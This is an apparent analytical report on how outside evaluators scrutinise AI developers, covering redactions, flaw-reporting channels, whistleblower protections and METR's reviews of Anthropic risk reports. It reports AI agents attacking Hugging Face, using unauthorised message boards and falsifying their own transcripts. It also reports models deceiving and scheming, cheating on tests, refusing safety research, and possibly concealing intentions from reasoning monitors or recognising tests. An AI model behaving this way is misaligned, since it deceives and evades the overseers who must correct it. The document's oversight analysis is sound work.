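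OpenAI's position depends on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies usually impose such terms on the firms they work with, and the terms do little harm to an ordinary supplier. But an embedded evaluator is there to inform the public about the company, and most of what it learns will be confidential in the usual contractual sense. A developer with no say over the evaluator's conclusions could still use the clause to remove the evidence for them. Control over evidence can be separated from control over conclusions. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let four companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control.

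### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an evaluator and a developer negotiated over a report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under a contract with METR. As usual, METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the AI agents that helped with its analysis.

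OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides worked together on wording to show readers where something was missing. The investigators would also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it.

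The agreement limited the team to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates and requested one of the questions, which was whether the benchmark its agents were attempting had contributed to their misbehaviour. The team did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although in July METR had called this a central question for such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs worked. It left out some events OpenAI had already described publicly, including agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May. A narrow scope can keep a fault out of a report as effectively as redaction, because nobody looks for it. The investigators listed these exclusions,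 so readers at least know what the team did not examine.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 80 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned, along with some of the messages the agents exchanged. After the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied roughly 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In the first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data to help them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue without it, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data.

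On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They took 100 messages at random, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The second draft therefore warned that the team could have missed important events.

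OpenAI invited the team back again. On 15 and 16 August it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team already had some of them. With this larger set, the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a specific action, and believed it had found the agents behind six more. It concluded that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

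The new material changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which became one of the report's three main conclusions. A report published after two days would have omitted this, even with no redactions.

Although the investigators could not demand data, they could tell readers what data they lacked. OpenAI made its third invitation in response to the gaps described in their second draft. The company may have wanted a more accurate account, but it also faced the prospect of the investigators publicly warning that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. That warning would have made the report much less useful to everyone, including OpenAI.

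OpenAI requested redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August. The report usually gives intellectual property as the reason. OpenAI removed details of how it trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and of how often the agents' computing environments reset. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in a private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. OpenAI also had them replace part of a name that an agent had given itself.

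Most of the marked redactions barely affect the report's account of what the agents did, but one makes it harder to check how complete the data were. The team calculated that resets had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' relevant running time, but judged that this overstated the lost activity and put the loss at 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure. The difference is small, and the message-tracing test is consistent with the lower figure, but readers have to take the adjustment on trust.

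OpenAI's comments went beyond redaction, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Developers can catch mistakes this way. The investigators at first mistook an agent's name for that of a phase in the agents' project, and learned otherwise on their last visit. Changes of emphasis are harder for readers to assess. A label reading "redacted for IP" shows them that something is missing, but they can't tell from the final text whether a finding was more prominent in an earlier draft.

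Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the fear of deterring future invitations had influenced their drafting and editing. A report that frightened every other developer into secrecy could leave the public knowing less. But the same reasoning would apply to any investigation of a company that can refuse the next one, and it would favour softening the findings that the company most dislikes. Readers of the footnote have reason to suspect that the report's tone is too mild, but they cannot tell from it by how much.

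In a comment on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one critic argued that the agents had begun planning before the period the team was allowed to study. The critic thought the team should have asked OpenAI to extend the period and, if it refused, said so publicly and withdrawn, or at least described the omission prominently. Another commenter noted that METR had some leverage because the investigation had already been announced.

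The team might have obtained more data by threatening to withdraw. But if it had left, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which the team neither saw before publication nor checked. Publishing with the limits clearly stated was probably the better choice, provided nobody treats the report as a full explanation of why the incident happened.

### Why visible redactions inform readers

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a seller gains little by hiding bad news from buyers who know the seller has the information. Suppose ten developers have taken the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each can publish its true score or say nothing, but cannot lie. If they all say nothing, readers will assume each has the average score of 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 or more will publish. Readers then know that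 the silent developers scored between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the developer with 2. The developer with 1 gains nothing by publishing, but readers can infer its score because it is the only one still silent.

This argument assumes that readers know a score exists and that publishing it can harm the developer only by lowering readers' opinion of it. Trade secrets make the second assumption false. A developer with an excellent safety record may still redact a passage because rivals would copy what it describes, so readers shouldn't treat every redaction as an admission of poor safety. If the redactions are invisible, the first assumption is also false, because readers who don't know that anything is missing have no reason to become suspicious.

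In the earlier example, 20 of 100 systems were unsafe. Suppose evaluators find faults in 18 of the unsafe systems, and developers redact the faults from nine of those reports. That leaves 91 reports with no visible fault, on 80 safe systems and 11 unsafe ones. The conclusions readers can draw depend on which of these reports contain marked redactions.

| Redactions in the 91 reports | Reports without a mark | Chance that an unmarked system is unsafe | Reports with a mark | Chance that a marked system is unsafe |
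|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers hide faults and leave no marks | 91 | about 12% | 0 | – |
| Developers mark every redaction and redact only faults | 82 | about 2% | 9 | 100% |
| Developers also redact real trade secrets from 20 reports on safe systems, with marks | 62 | about 3% | 29 | about 31% |
| Every report contains marked redactions | 0 | – | 91 | about 12% |

In the third case, a marked redaction raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 31%, and a report without one lowers it to 3%. A developer with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to redact as little as it can. But if developers routinely remove technical details, every report could easily contain marked redactions, and readers would learn nothing from the marks. They would then need someone who has seen the missing material to tell them whether it mattered.

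### Ways to limit the damage

If an agreement lets a developer redact any non-public information, the developer does not need to decide what harm it is trying to prevent. A stricter agreement would list the permitted grounds and require the developer to choose one for each redaction. Giving "IP" as the ground is better than no explanation, but the term covers both a training method that could save a rival a year of work and a number that is merely inconvenient. The evaluator could describe the type of information removed, for example "the number of resets", and say whether the developer's reason seems plausible.

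The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also asks for a time limit on redaction. The right limit depends on the reason for the redaction. A developer can release the details of a security weakness after fixing it, unless those details would help someone attack other systems. Many trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a developer could be required to restore the text after a year or give fresh reasons for keeping it secret. Instructions for making weapons and customers' names should stay out permanently. Late publication doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a model today, but it lets readers check whether the developer's past redactions were honest and judge its next report accordingly.

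An evaluator can say at once whether redactions affected its conclusions. According to a statement at the top of the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text notes it. In the last row of the table, truthful statements like this would distinguish the nine reports with hidden faults from the other 82. But the statement covers only what the evaluator considered important, and an outside specialist might have drawn a different conclusion from the missing evidence. An evaluator worried about its next invitation might also dismiss too much as unimportant, and a developer with a veto over the statement could make it worthless.

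Another safeguard is to let someone outside the company compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR (2025) did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version indicated them accurately. This finding is easier to believe because METR also published its disagreements with Anthropic, including its view that the company may have been overconfident about how reliably it could monitor the models.

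METR has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so an unredacted copy should also go to someone with more power. A developer's board can already see company secrets and can order managers to fix a fault. According to Fortune, OpenAI said its board's safety and security committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face attack. But directors have a duty to the company and may be as reluctant as its managers to publicise bad news before a share sale. A regulator has no such stake and could compare redactions from several developers, though it would need to protect the unredacted copies from hackers. Even if officials rarely read the copies, developers would know that someone could later check whether a deleted passage contained a trade secret.

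Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI include attestation, in which the developer formally states that a fact is true and the evaluator may then cite the statement. This helps when the evaluator cannot verify the fact or may not reveal how it learned it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave the investigators were unredacted, and the investigators reported this and added that they had seen no sign of redaction. They also attributed to OpenAI the claim that the internal model was never intended for release. Readers can therefore tell which claims the investigators checked and which came only from OpenAI.

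A developer can truthfully attest that every transcript it shared is unredacted and still mislead evaluators by leaving out the most revealing ones. OpenAI's first 80 transcripts were a selection, and the investigators had to ask how the company had chosen them. Evaluators should therefore ask developers to attest to the accuracy of the evidence, how they chose it and what they left out. An attestation is also more credible if a named executive signs it and would face legal penalties if it were false.

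## Channels through which criticism can be raised

Rules on redaction matter to people who have an agreement with a developer and a report to publish, but most people who notice a fault in an AI system have neither. They may be academics who have found a jailbreak, engineers who think their own company monitors its models too loosely, or customers who received a dangerous answer.

A recognised channel gives critics a known place to bring a criticism, someone with a duty to receive it, and protection from reprisals. A developer can provide some of these without the others. It may list an email address that nobody is assigned to read, or answer every message and still ban the researchers who wrote. Longino's recognised venues are a similar idea, but scientists need less protection because journal editors cannot close a critic's laboratory.

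### Researchers without a contract

Anyone who tests a commercial model needs an account and must accept the developer's terms of service to get one. Those terms usually forbid jailbreaking because criminals do it too. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and the developer's filters cannot distinguish that request from a criminal's.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can respond to outside testing of its model. The developer can suspend the researcher's account without giving a reason, which also stops the researcher's other work on that model. It might also sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or under part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking technical protections. It is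 uncertain how far either law applies to tricking a model. OpenAI has already argued, in defending a copyright suit, that the *New York Times* hacked ChatGPT by testing it.

The evidence of actual reprisals is thin. Longpre and colleagues knew of good-faith researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect them. Their one detailed case concerns a co-author of the paper, an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he showed that its image generator copied existing work. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Fear of reprisals seems to have affected research anyway, since researchers said they chose milder subjects or shared findings only with personal contacts. The sample did not include people who had given up such research altogether.

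The proposed safe harbour consists of two promises, both conditional on the researcher's conduct. The developer first publishes a disclosure policy that names the systems open to testing. Researchers must stay within that policy, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not harm users, and if they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

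In return, the developer legally promises not to sue. It treats the testing as authorised under computer-crime law, gives up copyright claims over bypassed protections, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith.

The second promise is technical and covers researchers' accounts. The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offers an appeal to those it suspends, and restores accounts it should not have closed. It also promises not to restrict research merely because the results could hurt the company. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse by those they approve. Alternatively, the developer could run an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

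Criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal promise protects only people who followed the rules, and that a court can examine their conduct afterwards. Reviewing conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for decisions about account access, because an impostor exposed a month later may already have instructions for making a pathogen. Vetting in advance therefore suits the most dangerous subjects, while appeals should be enough for research on subjects such as bias or copied images.

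Researchers' protection also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In March 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection. Most developers' safe harbours covered only conventional security problems such as account break-ins. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. No developer can promise immunity from criminal law, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

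Developers have since put more effort into bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats a model's protections against a whole class of dangerous requests. Google's AI bounty, launched the same year, excludes jailbreaks, which Google tells people to report through the product. A bounty gives researchers somewhere to send their reports and gives the recipient a reason to reply. But OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings, so the public might not hear of the faults they found.

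### Flaw reports that reach everyone affected

A researcher who finds a security hole in conventional software usually tells the maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a similar process for AI that would also cover faults unrelated to security. Ghosh's version includes an adjudication process, according to *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Stanford HAI's account of a workshop. Adjudication is a sensible addition because people dispute whether an answer is biased far more often than whether a program has crashed. At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that he disclosed AI vulnerabilities by doing little more than writing a paper and putting it online.

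The most developed plan is a 2025 paper with 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise. It would take a flaw through four stages:

1. The person who finds the flaw fills in a standard report, which identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is a type of bad answer, the report should say how often relevant prompts produce it.
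2. The developer receives the report through a dedicated interface, which lets people submit anonymously and follow the flaw until the developer fixes it. The developer also publishes its rules for testers, promises not to sue those who obey them, and ideally pays bounties for safety flaws as well as security ones.
3. A central Disclosure Coordination Center passes the report to everyone else the flaw may affect, such as other developers, app makers and government agencies.
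4. The public learns of the flaw after a delay, which the center sets for sensitive cases. Developers that need more time for a fix can ask it for an extension.

The third stage matters most among competitors. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI may leave Anthropic's and Google's customers exposed. OpenAI has little commercial reason to pass the warning on. A neutral center would not have that conflict of interest, but it would hold a collection of unrepaired weaknesses that attackers would want. Each extra recipient of a report could also leak it.

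MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) presents FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool developed with input from 49 experts. The team audited 12 existing reporting systems, including some run by developers. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), researchers often do not know what to report or where, and organisations that receive reports rarely share them. People with a serious finding may therefore fill in several different forms, and an affected company may still never hear of it.

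### Users

Users need no expertise to file a FLARE-AI report. According to Carnegie Mellon University, anyone can complete the form and choose where to send it, including government agencies, incident databases and developers. Ordinary users hold long, personal conversations in many languages, so they will sometimes find faults that no professional thought to test for.

Users' reports are harder to interpret. A user usually has one alarming transcript and cannot say whether the model gives that answer once in ten attempts or once in a million. The recipient would have to run the prompt repeatedly to find out. A hundred similar complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they do not give a failure rate unless someone knows how many people asked the same thing and had no problem.

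Customers who report problems may also need protection. A customer who reports that a model explained how to make a poison has to show the developer a conversation that may itself break the terms of service. Anonymous reporting reduces the risk of being penalized for it. The channel's greatest weakness is that submitting a report does not oblige anyone at the developer to open it.

### Contracted evaluators

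A contracted evaluator has permission to run the tests and a named contact at the developer. That contact may belong to the team whose work the evaluator is criticising, which is why the AI Evaluator Forum, in its letter, asks for a direct line to the board. The late-2026 pilots have their own escalation routes.

Deborah Raji, an AI auditor then at the Mozilla Foundation, told the Stanford workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive provides some protection. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation. But a developer can let the contract run out and invite someone else next time, and it would be very hard to prove that criticism was the reason.

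Evaluators also depend on an unofficial channel, the developer's staff, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Korbak told colleagues he was worried that METR would not get enough access, while the company's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. An evaluator with a contact like Korbak is more likely to find a fault, as long as the contact can speak freely.

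### Employees and the law

Employees see problems before outsiders do, and they have the most to lose by describing them. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise in writing never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company soon released most former employees from the promise.

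The secrecy was itself harmful. Outsiders did not know that many former staff had, in effect, been paid to keep quiet, so they could reasonably have taken the silence as a sign that those staff had no serious complaints. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of very advanced AI.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

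California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk counts as catastrophic if, for example, it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

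SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside evaluators, or an engineer in another department who notices something alarming. It also protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR has no protection under SB 53. The 2024 signatories had asked for an independent expert recipient, but California did not include one.

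Employees may also use an approved channel without much result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

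### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly expressed alarm about the direction of AI. Korbak and Balesni had also argued inside the company against designing new models that would write down less of their reasoning and so be harder to monitor.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under METR's contract, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' private Signal messages with him, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential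 information to The Information.

Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on model designs with Greenblatt, but said he had permission to discuss it with him and had first removed company secrets. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access to that inbox, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential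 information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI disputes this account. It said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement referring to a breach of trust beyond what they had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went further than their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said that its staff had not been allowed to use Signal for this, though that was not the only reason for the firings, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

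The public evidence does not settle the matter. A company may fairly dismiss people who pass on designs valuable to rivals, and disappearing messages destroy the record that could show whether anyone did. Korbak replied that such messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is also true. Some evidence favours OpenAI's claim that it tolerated dissent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that, before the dismissals, Korbak wrote on Twitter that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. But OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. It generally keeps employment matters private, which usually protects the employee, though Balesni had publicly invited it to write to the three with any specific concerns.

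Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its remaining staff cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Suppose five employees know of a fault, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 83%, but it falls to 41% if fear cuts each person's chance to 10%. The true figures are unknown, but the example shows how a few dismissals could hide faults from evaluators even if the evaluators' own terms stayed the same.

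Clear rules on contact with auditors would help both staff and companies. Korbak wants companies to say how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has begun to do this by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures. A developer could require staff to use an app that keeps a record, which would protect an innocent employee as well as the company. It could also give dismissed safety staff written reasons and let an independent person check the evidence, much as Longpre and colleagues propose for researchers who lose their accounts. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

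### What aviation's reporting system could offer

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a ridge while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge weeks earlier, but only that airline's pilots had received a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports.

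The Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, has received more than two million reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes an incident to NASA, whose analysts may call back with questions. The analysts then remove the name and other identifying details, and return to the reporter the part of the form that identifies them, stamped as proof of the date. NASA warns the relevant organisations of urgent hazards and publishes the anonymous reports in a database.

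Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

The AI industry could quite easily copy the practice of sending reports to a separate recipient. Staff at several developers could report near misses, such as an agent that almost escaped its test environment, to a body that neither employs them nor regulates their company. That body could notice the same failure at three companies before any of them knew about the others, and warn all of them without saying where it had happened first.

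Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Tens of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a handful of people may know about a particular training run, so a manager could often tell who wrote a report even with the name removed. AI reports would also contain trade secrets far more often than pilots' reports do. The recipient would need strong security and might have to publish patterns across companies instead of individual reports.

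The immunity that aviation's reporting scheme offers pilots fits AI employees poorly. A pilot fears losing a government licence, and the government can promise not to take it away. An AI researcher has no such licence and fears being fired or sued, so the promise would have to bind the employer, by contract or by law. Aviation's scheme also covers honest mistakes, mostly the reporter's own. An employee who says executives are knowingly releasing a model too early is accusing other people of a deliberate choice, and would need whistleblower protection instead.

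## The duty to respond to criticism

A developer may ignore a criticism even when it arrives through a good channel. One of Longino's conditions for objective criticism is uptake, which requires the criticised party to respond visibly, either by changing its claim or conduct or by explaining why it has not.

A developer can respond properly to a finding by rejecting it, provided it publishes a good reason. Thanking the evaluator and agreeing is not enough if the developer then changes nothing. Publishing the evaluator's report without a response lets readers see the criticism but leaves them guessing whether the developer has an answer.

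### Degrees of uptake

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches nearly all harmful actions by its AI agents, and an evaluator finds that it misses one in five. The developer could respond in several ways.

| Response | What the developer does | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Confirms that it has received the finding | Whether it accepts the finding |
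| Reasoned reply | Explains why it accepts or rejects the finding | Whether anything will change |
| Changed claim | Corrects its report to say that the system catches about 80% | Whether the system will improve |
| Changed practice | Improves the system | Whether the improvement works |
| Repeat test | Lets the evaluator test the system again and publish the result | How the system handles actions the evaluator didn't try |

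An acknowledgement stops the developer from later claiming that it never heard of the problem, but it does not count as uptake on its own. Responses lower in the table give readers more information, but they are not always necessary. If 80% is good enough for the system's purpose, correcting the claim may be all the developer needs to do. A developer that improves the system without correcting its report leaves earlier readers misinformed about the risk they were running.

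### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little catastrophic risk. METR agreed with the conclusion every time but objected to parts of the reasoning, so the reviews show how a developer treats criticism that does not dispute its main claim.

The first argument concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

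In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the first of these claims and mostly accepted the other two. It mainly objected that a model might not need to write down a bad intention to act on it, especially if training had taught it not to mention such things. The absence of suspicious reasoning was therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic had suggested. METR still thought the risk was low, both because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

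Anthropic told METR that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for admitting to bad behaviour may learn to stop admitting it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about how it had addressed the problem in three models.

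An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. But METR published only the totals for the draft, so readers could not see most of the criticisms that Anthropic had answered.

METR fixed this in 2026 by publishing two versions of its reviews, one of Anthropic's original text and one that accounted for revisions, with a list of the issues it had dropped. The second argument it reviewed was that Claude Opus 4.6 also carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic produced a revised report six days later.

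The revision led METR to drop two significant issues, six minor ones and one that the two sides had already resolved privately. For example, Anthropic originally focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the likely source of dangerous goals. METR objected that other stages of training could also produce them.

METR's two main objections still applied after the revision. The first was that Anthropic's tests for bad intentions would be less informative if Opus 4.6 could recognise them as tests, and METR knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The second was that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the model could have hidden bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It did not report why Anthropic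 left these weaknesses in the argument.

Anthropic satisfied METR with some answers that it did not make public. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the issue, so the public has to trust METR's judgement that the explanation was good.

METR's third review, published in May, covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main evidence was the same employee survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could.

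Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR reported that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers.

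METR also objected that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed it met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", surveying more people and wording the questions more neutrally.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. An AI system that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic already accepts the principle behind this objection. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress crosses the same threshold as full automation. A developer has much less excuse for leaving an objection unanswered when it is based on the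 developer's own standard than when it is based on one the developer never adopted and could reasonably dispute.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The updated review assumed both changes, but METR recommended that people read the original review. This was sensible because a promised correction does not help anyone who reads the uncorrected report. Four significant and three minor issues remained even in the updated review.

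None of the three exchanges led to a published repeat test. In 2025 METR briefly considered using its collection of misbehaviour by AI agents to test Anthropic's monitors. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR decided that the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect.

### Criticism that arrives after the release

All three reviews came too late to affect the release of the models they covered. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, three months before METR officially began its first review. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after launching the model, and METR received the unredacted version the next day.

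The delay also affected METR's conclusions. In March METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. METR's own tests and the model's record in public use had persuaded it otherwise. That record was real evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model. A reviewer who had seen only Anthropic's argument before the launch might well have told the company that the argument was insufficient.

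Late criticism can still improve the next model or report, and a developer can sometimes fix a product that is already on sale. In 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, found two security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A bad tendency that a model acquired in training may take much longer to remove, and users are exposed to it in the meantime.

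Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception and scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely corrected the behaviour. Apollo's advice may not have been decisive, because Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic later let METR discuss the early version with Apollo, so METR could compare Apollo's account with Anthropic's.

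METR found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in its tests, but the finding did not stop the model's release. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the date on METR's report. The release may have been reasonable, since cheating on a test is far from causing a catastrophe. But readers could not tell from the release how much weight OpenAI had given METR's finding.

Under Anthropic's current procedure, the decision still comes before the outside review. The chief executive and another senior official approve a risk report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. Outside reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could arrive up to 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to work towards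 finishing outside reviews before the board sees a report, but it has not committed to this.

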